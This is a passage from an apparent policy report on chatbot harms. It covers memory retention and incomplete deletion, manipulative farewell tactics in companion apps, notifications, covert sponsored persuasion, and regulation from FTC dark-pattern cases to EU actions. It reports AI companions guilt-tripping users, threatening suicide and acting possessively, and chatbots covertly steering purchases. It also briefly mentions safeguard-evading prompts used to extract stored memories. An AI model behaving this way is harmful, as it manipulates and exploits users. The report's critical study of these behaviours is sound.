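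In the study by Dash and colleagues, the psychological information was mostly goals and preferences, but some entries recorded loneliness or a fear of failure. About 7% of entries contained data that European law gives special protection, such as details about health or religion, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

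Dash and colleagues also tested how faithful the memories were to what users had written. They report that 84% were grounded in users' messages, but they measured this by matching words, and a note can reuse someone's words and still misrepresent them. A language model that judged meaning rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that the model did not have access to. Others went slightly beyond what the user had written. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

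The 41% figure for health information needs more caution because most of those entries recorded a person's age, gender or occupation, which the researchers counted as health-related context. Their separate risk score gives a lower figure of 18%, with the other 82% of all entries rated as containing no personal health data.

Zaman and Hoque rated 3.6% of conversations and 3.6% of memory entries as high or extreme risk, so their totals don't support their claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk information. Their stronger point is that ChatGPT may save a cough as a lasting trait when the person who asked about it expected the matter to end there. They give examples of this, with details changed to protect users, but do not count how often it happened.

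### Testing storage and deletion from outside

Donated data shows what a company chose to include in the download. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) instead tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika as users encounter them. They invented two people with personal details too unusual for a chatbot to guess. Software disclosed these details in ordinary conversations and later asked the chatbots about them, both directly and with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. The team ran about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

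On average, the memory users could see contained about 20% less information than the chatbots had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the chatbots revealed, but all five still disclosed some details, including some about health and self-harm.

Pasted text could also add to memory by accident. When the software pasted in documents or emails that contained words such as "remember", Copilot stored 25% more personal details and Claude 15% more. In a separate demonstration, Gemini, which had permission to send emails, disclosed 31.9% of the stored details to an outside recipient.

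The test used only two invented people, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger test. But one detail that reappears is enough to show that a deletion was incomplete, although an outsider can't confirm that a deletion was complete.

### From a list to a summary

ChatGPT's older list showed each saved memory as a separate entry that a user could read and delete. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*, OpenAI said the June 2026 change gave users "more visibility and control". Zaman and Hoque found that by September the summary had replaced the list as the default, and that the data users could download no longer seemed to include memory entries. If the entries are missing, researchers can't repeat either study of donated memories on accounts that use the new system.

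OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", so a user who finds no mention of a past illness there can't conclude that ChatGPT won't use it in a reply. Users can switch back to the list where that option is available. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one participant who had relied on the list to control how ChatGPT behaved called the change "really disruptive".

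The old list was also incomplete, because ChatGPT drew on past chats as well, and the summary now shows some of what it took from them. ChatGPT can also show the sources behind a personalized reply, though not necessarily all of them. The change lets ordinary users see more, but it removed the itemized record that auditors need. A regulator could restore that record by requiring companies to include every stored memory in users' data downloads.

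*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people thought less of a chatbot with memory when they could not see what it had stored, and more of it when they could.

### Weighing a twelve-hour limit

Nearly all the major chatbots have memory, so its presence doesn't distinguish the harmful ones from the rest. Of the seven that Jarin and colleagues list, only Mistral's leaves memory off by default. The justification for New York's twelve-hour limit on using minors' personal information therefore depends on the harm the limit prevents.

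The privacy argument for limiting a chatbot's memory across conversations is fairly good. A chatbot that can't bring up last month's diagnosis can't reveal it to a brother who borrows the phone or include it in an email. But this restriction doesn't apply to what the company stores, so a thief who breaks into its servers could still take the diagnosis.

The case for the rule is weaker on sycophancy, partly because of the rule's wording. A note that a user has diabetes is clearly health information, but a note that the user thinks lying to friends is fine may not count as personal information at all. Opinions of that kind caused most of the problems in the tests by Bensal and colleagues. Lawmakers have almost no direct evidence that a time limit would help with attachment or delusions.

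The limit also burdens people who need continuity, such as someone with a long illness who would have to explain it again at every session. The problem could be more serious in a crisis. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that he has been thinking about suicide. On Thursday, in a new conversation, he asks for help deciding which friends should get his guitar and his games. Giving away possessions can be a warning sign, but without Monday's conversation the request looks like tidying up. OpenAI says it may use limited context in rare, high-risk situations even when a user has turned memory off. New York's rule, read literally, could forbid that for minors.

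Nobody has yet measured how often memory helps a chatbot recognize a crisis, and a sycophantic chatbot might misuse what a user said in an earlier conversation. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by allowing companies to use earlier disclosures of danger only to respond to danger.

Rules based on the type of information are another alternative to a time limit. Xu and colleagues collected 179 cases in which people wanted an AI system to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences that privacy laws don't usually list. They then built FENCE, a tool that lets users keep chosen categories out of memory while still letting the chatbot use that information in the current conversation. The 15 people who tried it found it easier to use and more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards.

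But a teenager who excluded everything about his mental health from the chatbot's memory would lose the same warning on Thursday. Category rules would therefore need the safety exception too. An inspector could check that exception by using a test account to mention suicidal thoughts in one conversation and ask about giving away a guitar in the next.

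## Whether notifications, farewell messages and hidden ranking predict harm

Companies decide whether a chatbot contacts users who are away, how it answers a goodbye, and which characters, products or sources appear first. In experiments, manipulative farewells kept people talking, and a persuasive chatbot changed which products people chose. Few of those experiments measured whether anyone became lonelier, more dependent or more distressed.

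### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, led the main study of farewell pressure. He told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that a goodbye is "a very clear instance when the user wants to leave". In preliminary work, he and his colleagues found that nearly a quarter of users of three companion apps said goodbye before leaving, more often after longer conversations. Users who close the app without saying goodbye never see a farewell message.

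The team then audited six apps, collecting 200 replies to goodbyes from each. A language model played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people sorted the replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
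| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer or asks another question | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies combined tactics.

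Manipulative replies made up 59% of PolyBuzz's total, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a mental wellness app, produced none, so a company can evidently build a companion that doesn't manipulate users when they try to leave.

The overall share of manipulative replies was 43% in an earlier draft of the research and 37.4% in a later one. The latest summary, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), gives it as "over one-third", which is consistent with the revised figure. The 37.4% is an average for the five apps that used the tactics, and including Flourish's 200 replies lowers it to 31%. Neither 37.4% nor 31% is the rate a typical user would encounter, because the audit weighted every app equally, regardless of how many people use it.

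Farewell pressure is a tendency, but outsiders can measure it much more easily than flattery. The two people who sorted the replies agreed almost perfectly, and 200 goodbyes give a margin of error of about six percentage points for an app like Replika. The behaviour also appeared after only four exchanges, so a tester does not need long conversations to find it. But a short test cannot show how a companion responds to someone who has talked to it every night for a year.

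### What manipulative farewells do to people

De Freitas and colleagues tested the effects in three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then sent a stock goodbye. The researchers tested five of the six tactics, randomly assigning each person a reply that used one of them or a neutral farewell. Participants could then click a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They earned a bonus for the extra time but did not know this in advance.

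| Reply to the goodbye | Further seconds in the chat | Further messages | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 2 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 14 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 11 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 10 |

All five farewell tactics increased engagement. The headline claim that manipulative farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times comes from the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. The multiple is large because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds.

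#### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The fear-of-missing-out message was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It made people curious, and the researchers linked that curiosity to the extra engagement. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer. Some people wrote back briefly to object. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement.

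The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative farewell. In about three-quarters of them, participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out message raised participants' curiosity ratings from about 51 to 68 out of 100 compared with a neutral message, but they rated their enjoyment at about 57 with either one. The message kept people talking without increasing their enjoyment, though they did not seem to dislike it either. The explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but could only ask people afterwards how they had felt.

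That experiment also found the tactic equally effective after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on an established relationship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that stronger attachment makes appeals for care more effective, because the user has more at stake when a companion simulates distress. The experiment cannot test that prediction, because it only compared conversations ten minutes apart in length with a chatbot the users didn't know.

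#### Why the market may not correct it

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after coercive restraint and 70 after emotional neglect. The fear-of-missing-out message was no worse than the neutral farewell, with an average of 43.

Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid clingy messages but not curiosity hooks, which work best and carry the least commercial risk. People rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but this did not seem to put them off the app. The HBS AI Institute summary reports that curiosity has less effect when people perceive an intent to manipulate them. Teaching users to recognise the trick might therefore help more than reminding them that the chatbot is a machine. Michal Luria of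 the Center for Democracy & Technology told Karpas that nearly all users already know that.

New York's law has the same gap as the market. Its ban on emotional appeals would cover a companion telling a 15-year-old "I exist solely for you", but probably not one saying "I want to say one more thing", because that message makes no emotional appeal and claims no relationship.

#### When a longer conversation becomes harmful

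Staying longer in a chat is not harmful in itself. People also linger in conversations with friends, and a user might be glad to have heard what the chatbot added as they were leaving.

The extra time in these experiments was also short. If a user said goodbye to a companion three times a day, 37% of the replies were manipulative, and each of those worked as well as the fear-of-missing-out message, the user would spend about a minute and a half longer in the app each day. Attached users might stay much longer than paid participants new to the chatbot, and one more message at midnight could easily lead to another hour of chatting. But if the effect is typically this small, lost time is unlikely to be the main harm. Farewell pressure would do more damage by frightening people or making them feel responsible for the chatbot.

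*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* provides some evidence on longer conversations, using chat logs from people who came to harm. Conversations continued more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The romance may have prolonged the conversations, or people already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic. Either explanation fits the logs, which also don't isolate the effect of farewells.

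### Companions that resist a breakup

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied people with much more at stake than the participants in De Freitas's experiments. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Most also shared excerpts from their chats.

In the most serious case, a Character.AI user's companion became possessive and told her to change out of a dress she planned to wear to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She told the researchers that this scared her a lot, even though she knew the companion wasn't a real person, and that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

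Another participant decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. When she logged back in for the study several years later, the companion told her it had missed her. A third participant, who used the app BIMOBIMO, had arguments in which her AI boyfriend would angrily block her. Winning him back quickly used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

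These accounts are more direct evidence of emotional harm than an extra 82 seconds in an experiment, but they show that the source of a harmful message can be hard to identify. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide and based it on a book character with a mental illness. The threat may have come mainly from the character's description rather than from anything the company did to retain users, though the company supplied the model and could have blocked the message.

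Chen and Hiniker describe AI companions as designed to keep their users, but interviews with 16 people cannot establish what the designers intended or how common such behaviour is. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, and all of them chose which excerpts to share. Six of the 16 had ended their relationships, so the pressure to stay did not always work.

Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a breakup gracefully. An inspector could test this by telling a companion, after a week of conversation, that the relationship is over. Threats of self-harm by the companion are serious enough that a regulator could reasonably act on a few confirmed cases, without waiting for evidence of how often they occur.

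### Notifications

Notifications are the easiest of these features to observe, and Rauh and colleagues' tester received dozens a day from Linky. But there is little research on how chatbot notifications affect users, and the closest studies measure engagement.

*PaRT* (2025) tested a social chatbot that raised topics itself, using the user's profile and current information from the web. In a seven-day experiment, half the users got this version and half got one that waited for them to lead. Conversations averaged 297 seconds with the passive version and 362 with the active one, an increase of 22%. This suggests that a chatbot that takes the initiative can hold people's attention, but users may have stayed longer because the topics were more interesting. The test also covered only behaviour within the app, so it does not show how people respond to notifications.

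Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, studied unprompted messages. They gave nine colleagues an AI companion called Lita on Slack, a workplace messaging service, for about a month. Every three minutes or so, the software checked whether Lita should start a conversation. A second check blocked most of the candidate messages, and Lita sent 441 out of 57,038.

Users replied within an hour to 22.4% of these unprompted messages, compared with 72.6% of the messages Lita sent in response to their own. Someone who has just written to a chatbot is already paying attention to it, so the difference doesn't show that unprompted messages are ineffective. Some of those conversations might never have happened without the unprompted messages, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

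The participants did not become noticeably attached to Lita. Six of the nine described it as someone they didn't really know yet, and one called it a drifting ghost. But Lita was a colleague's research project with strict limits on when it could write, whereas a commercial companion sends notifications to people who may already love it.

#### What experiments on phone notifications add

Experiments on ordinary phone notifications provide better evidence of cause. Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016), in *"Silence Your Phones"*, asked 221 students to spend one week with alerts on and their phones within reach, and another with alerts off and their phones away. The students reported more inattention and restlessness in the week with alerts.

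Delivering notifications in batches may help users more than turning them all off. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to receive notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. People who received them in three batches a day reported better mood and less stress than those who received them as usual. People who received none got few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something.

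Chatbot notifications are probably disruptive too, since a buzzing phone distracts a pupil no matter who sent the message. A limit of a few notifications a day, at predictable times, would be a sensible rule to test. But these experiments changed notifications from every app at once, including messages from friends and family, so silencing one chatbot would reduce distraction less and perhaps be less likely to make people feel cut off.

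The experiments also provide little evidence about the content of a companion's notifications. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was visiting her boyfriend when her AI companion messaged her to ask why she was with someone else and claimed, "I could be better." She disliked this, but the study reports no lasting effect on the relationship. Another participant suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but still felt that the companion might need her company to feel alive.

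A company could test the effect of such messages fairly easily. It could randomly assign users to receive neutral notifications, emotional ones or none, and then ask all of them about their sleep, loneliness and time with other people.

### Where chatbots rank and who pays

Ranking happens in several parts of a chatbot product. A companion app selects the characters shown on its first screen. Many general-purpose chatbots suggest the next question to ask. When a user asks for tent recommendations or a news summary, the chatbot selects a few products or sources. An advertising system may then add a sponsored item.

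Character rankings can influence audits too. In De Freitas's study, researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI using characters chosen at random from the popular ones on the screen. If an app promotes its clingiest characters, new users and auditors will meet more of them.

#### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google

Advertising in AI products has spread quickly. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended ads to the AI-written summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By late August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and the ads were available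 in 89 countries.

OpenAI says its advertising revenue helps support the free version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so the revenue came to about a dollar per user per year. To pay for much of the service with advertising, OpenAI would have to show more ads or charge more for them. It is already adding ad formats. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows an ad with product images that appears while ChatGPT is generating a picture.

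*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, rather than only matching ads to keywords, before advertisers compete in an auction. A user who has spent ten messages planning a kitchen renovation could therefore get an ad based on the whole plan. An outside tester can see the ad, but not how the system interpreted the conversation or which bids lost.

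When OpenAI announced the ads, it said it would label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. That separation matters because experiments suggest that advertisers gain much more from what a chatbot says than from the top spot in a list.

#### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the displayed books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

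After the task, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who said they had noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
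| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Simply placing sponsored books first in the chatbot's list raised their share only slightly above chance, and not significantly above their share with the search engine. Telling the chatbot to promote them more than doubled their share. Hidden ranking, in the narrow sense of secretly ordering results, therefore seems much less powerful than hidden persuasion in the text that describes them.

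The chatbots persuaded people partly by underselling the alternatives. They praised sponsored books and gave the others short, flat descriptions with more caveats. Sponsored books did especially well in conversations where the chatbot undersold the others more. An auditor who looked only for exaggerated praise would miss much of the technique.

Only 22.3% of people in the openly persuasive condition said they had noticed any bias. The warning and "Sponsored" labels raised detection but had no statistically significant effect on choices. They may still have had a modest effect, since the observed drop was 5.7 percentage points and a rough calculation from the reported errors is compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The researchers also recruited the people who saw labels a few weeks after those who did not, which weakens the comparison. Labels are worth having,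 but this experiment gives little reason to expect them to offset a chatbot's persuasion.

It is less clear whether the participants were worse off. People who had faced persuasion were about as likely as everyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. The average book price was only $7.40, so a poor choice cost little.

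The stakes can be higher with other products. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that most of 23 leading models, when gently instructed to favour a sponsored flight, recommended it even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. A simple defence, having the user ask for a table, worked in 12 models. A table presumably makes it harder for the chatbot to leave out the cheaper flight. But users would ask for one only if they suspected a problem or were in the habit of comparing options.

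#### What social media feeds suggest

The largest experiments on ranking changed people's social media feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments from around the 2020 US election that gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts. After three months, their political attitudes and polarization had not changed significantly.

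In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) changed the content of the feed more directly. They cut material from like-minded sources by about a third for some of their 23,377 participants and found no measurable effect on political attitudes.

A more targeted change did have an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. Ten days of this shifted feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

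These results fit the book experiment fairly well. Ranking clearly changes what people see and how long they stay, but reordering a feed does not easily change what they think. The studies are weaker evidence about emotional harm because they mainly concerned politics. Someone who has held a political opinion for twenty years may be much harder to influence than a lonely 14-year-old choosing a first AI companion. A feed also shows many posts from many people, whereas a chatbot may give a single recommendation and argue for it.

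No experiment of this quality has tested the order of characters in a companion app, which is the ranking most relevant to emotional harm. Researchers could randomly assign new adult users to see either romantic characters or study partners first, then track how much they use the app and how they feel. Without such an experiment, regulators don't know whether the characters shown first make a difference.

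### Comparing the three features

| | Farewell messages | Notifications | Hidden ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of observation | A few hundred goodbyes give a usable rate | A tester only has to wait | Order and labels are visible, but the reasons are not |
| Evidence of cause | Strong for a minute or so of extra engagement | Thin for chatbots; better for phone alerts in general | Strong for persuasive wording; weak for order alone |
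| Harm shown | Fear and pressure in a few interviews | Inattention and stress from phone alerts | Covert influence on purchases, with little evidence of emotional harm |

Farewell pressure looks the most promising as a warning sign. Its rate ranges from zero to 59% across apps, so, unlike memory, it could in principle separate harmful products from harmless ones. But nobody has checked whether users of the apps with high rates fare worse. Character.AI, whose maker faced claims over several teenagers' suicides, had less than half PolyBuzz's rate. This is weak evidence, since the number of lawsuits depends partly on how many people use an app, but it is a good reason not to rank apps by danger using their farewell rates.

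The case for removing a feature also depends on what users would lose. Few people would miss messages saying that their companion will suffer if they go to bed, so banning these messages needs less evidence than banning memory. Users may want some notifications, such as reminders they requested to take medicine or practise Spanish. A limit on unrequested messages would preserve those uses.

Paid persuasion needs a different kind of check, because an outside tester cannot easily tell whether a brand the chatbot favours has paid. An inspector who can read the system prompt and the advertising contracts could find out quickly.

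## What dark-pattern enforcement and children's design codes have achieved

Regulators have already used companies' internal documents in cases about checkout pages and subscription buttons. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has won large settlements over dark patterns. The European Union has challenged infinite scroll, and Britain has enforced a design code for children's data since 2021. Companies changed many products in response, but hardly anyone has measured whether users were better off.

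### How the FTC proves a dark-pattern case

The FTC mainly enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair practices rather than a list of forbidden designs. A design is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid, and the design's benefits don't outweigh that injury. For subscriptions that renew automatically, a separate federal law requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop the charges, according to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*.

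The FTC builds a case from what users saw, what they did and what the company knew. An outside tester can record the screens, but evidence of what users did and what the company knew usually comes from complaints, sales data and internal documents.

#### Epic Games

Epic Games makes *Fortnite*, a video game popular with children. The FTC alleged that the game's confusing controls led players to buy items by pressing a single button, and that children could run up charges without a parent's involvement. Some players paid for an item when they only meant to preview it or wake the game from sleep mode.

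Many customers complained and disputed the charges with their card companies. Epic Games employees also raised concerns, according to *FTC Announces $520 Million in Penalties for Fortnite Game Maker*, published by EPIC, a privacy group with no connection to the company. The complaints were evidence that players often bought things by mistake, and the employees' concerns were evidence that the company knew.

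In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds and a $275 million penalty for violating children's privacy. It also had to get customers' clear consent before charging them and stop locking the accounts of people who disputed a charge. Purchases in *Fortnite* and two other Epic games became clearer and slower, according to MCV's *The FTC has ordered Epic Games to pay $245 million to consumers*.

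The privacy part of the FTC's case against Epic Games is the closer precedent for chatbots. *Fortnite* had voice and text chat switched on by default, and the FTC alleged that this exposed children and teenagers to bullying and threats from strangers. The FTC was willing to treat a default setting as unfair partly because of emotional harm, and the settlement required protective defaults. But because Epic settled, no court ruled on that argument, and the harm came from other players rather than from text the product generated.

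#### Amazon Prime

The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 over its Prime subscription, which then cost $139 a year. At checkout, customers saw a prominent button to join and a much fainter link to continue without Prime, according to the law firm Katten. On phones, they had to scroll to the bottom of the page to learn the price and that the subscription would renew. One button for declining read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the cancellation process, according to Fortune (2025).

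A tester could have recorded all of this from outside. Amazon could have defended a large button as ordinary salesmanship, but its internal documents made that defence much harder. They often referred to "accidental" sign-ups, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The FTC alleged that employees had asked for fixes and that executives held back because the changes would reduce revenue. Another article in Fortune (2025) reports that employees called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's long poem.

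The company's knowledge also affected the size of the payment. Under the subscription law, the FTC can win civil penalties only if a company knew it was breaking the rules or the circumstances imply that it did.

Before the trial, the court found that Amazon had breached the requirement to disclose its terms clearly, JURIST reports. The court left the disputes over consent and cancellation for the trial. Amazon settled in September 2025, so no court decided whether the six-click cancellation process was unlawful.

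Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement with the FTC consisted of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for an estimated 35 million customers, according to StreamTV Insider's *Amazon to pay $2.5B to settle FTC charges over deceptive Prime practices*. The $1.5 billion averages about $43 a customer, or less than four months of Prime membership. Fortune suggests that Amazon's executives had good reason to be pleased with the settlement.

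Amazon must now offer a clear button for declining Prime and let customers cancel easily by the method they used to join. These terms bind only Amazon. In 2025, a court struck down the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule for subscriptions generally, as the law firm Proskauer notes, so the FTC still has to pursue many of these designs one company at a time.

#### From unwanted charges to unwanted attachment

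In the purchase cases, the design caused harm almost immediately, because a customer who never meant to subscribe lost money when the payment went through. Experiments also support the causal link. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered Americans a data-protection plan. About 11% accepted it on a neutral screen, 26% with mild dark patterns and 42% with aggressive ones.

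Emotional harm from a chatbot takes longer to develop than harm from an unwanted charge, and it has more possible causes. The FTC's method would be easiest to apply to the paid parts of companion apps, such as extra messages. To prove that a chatbot fosters dependence, the FTC would need evidence like Amazon's documents on "accidental" sign-ups. An internal survey in which users said they had meant to stop chatting an hour earlier would be a good start.

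### Europe's rules on manipulative design and ranking

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates design more directly. It bans online platforms from building interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples include giving one option more prominence, repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

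Article 27 requires a platform to state in plain language the main criteria its recommendations depend on, explain why some count more than others, and describe any options users have to change them. The platform can still choose the criteria. Users would learn the main criteria behind a ranking that is otherwise hidden, but outsiders still couldn't verify the platform's account.

Both articles apply to platforms, meaning services that store users' content and distribute it to the public. A companion app that recommends characters created by other users may well qualify. A private conversation with ChatGPT fits the definition much less well. Article 25 also excludes practices that EU consumer and data protection law already cover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). In a May policy brief, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argued that the DSA's scope and enforcement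 were insufficient to prevent harm from design.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). One of the three grounds was the blue check mark, which anyone could buy but which suggested that X had verified the account's owner. This was a fairly traditional case of deception, because a visible symbol misled users.

#### TikTok's rewards and its feed

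The clearest European example of a company withdrawing a feature is the rewards program in TikTok Lite, a version of TikTok. Users earned points for tasks such as watching videos and could exchange the points for gift cards. TikTok launched the app in France and Spain in April 2024, and the European Commission objected that the company had not first assessed whether the rewards could be addictive. TikTok suspended the program within days and promised that August to keep it out of the EU permanently. But the program was new, so TikTok gave up much less than it would by changing its main feed.

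The case about TikTok's main app has moved more slowly. The European Commission opened it in February 2024 and issued its first findings, on addictive design, two years later. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations as addictive features. Findings on the protection of minors followed in July, and findings on "rabbit holes" followed on 6 November. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

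The Commission names visible features, but the DSA does not ban infinite scroll. Isola explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) that the November findings rest on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess serious risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These requirements are much closer to a duty of care than to a list of banned features. The Commission argues that TikTok assessed the risks poorly and did too little to reduce them.

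TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, but investigators found that the company had not analysed them properly (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). A chatbot company would be open to similar criticism if it recorded in an assessment that its memory feature may deepen delusions and then did nothing.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion based on the $186 billion that ByteDance reportedly hoped to earn in 2025. All three sets of findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest them before any final decision.

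### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a broader law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act would replace 27 national versions of the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices with a single regulation. It would cover any business with an online interface, so chatbot companies could not avoid it by arguing that they are not platforms. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and companies would have 12 months to comply after the law entered into force.

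The proposal combines a general ban on manipulative interfaces with a blacklist. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the blacklist has ten entries, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation. New York's attorney general has a similar but narrower power over chatbot features.

#### An off switch for addictive features

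Article 17 covers features likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to let users switch them off. The Commission rejected having them off by default for everyone, partly because this might disrupt business models and users' experience.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises that choice on behalf of the digital-rights group EDRi. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and people blamed the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure leaves out respondents who opposed any action, so it doesn't show what users in general want. But the objection to off switches is sound, because the people most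 absorbed in a companion chatbot are probably the least likely to look for one.

ITIF (2026), the think tank that opposed many of the American bills, objects to the whole category. It points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, says the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the features cause addiction, and asks whether books and television would count as addictive too. The point about evidence is partly right for chatbots, where experiments have shown attachment and longer conversations but not clinical addiction. But consumer law doesn't normally require a diagnosis, and the Amazon case didn't require proof that customers were ill. An off switch also restricts companies and users much less than a ban, so it needs less evidence.

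The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. This figure is a forecast, and time lost to unwanted scrolling is easier to value in money than the loss of a friendship.

#### What would change for chatbots

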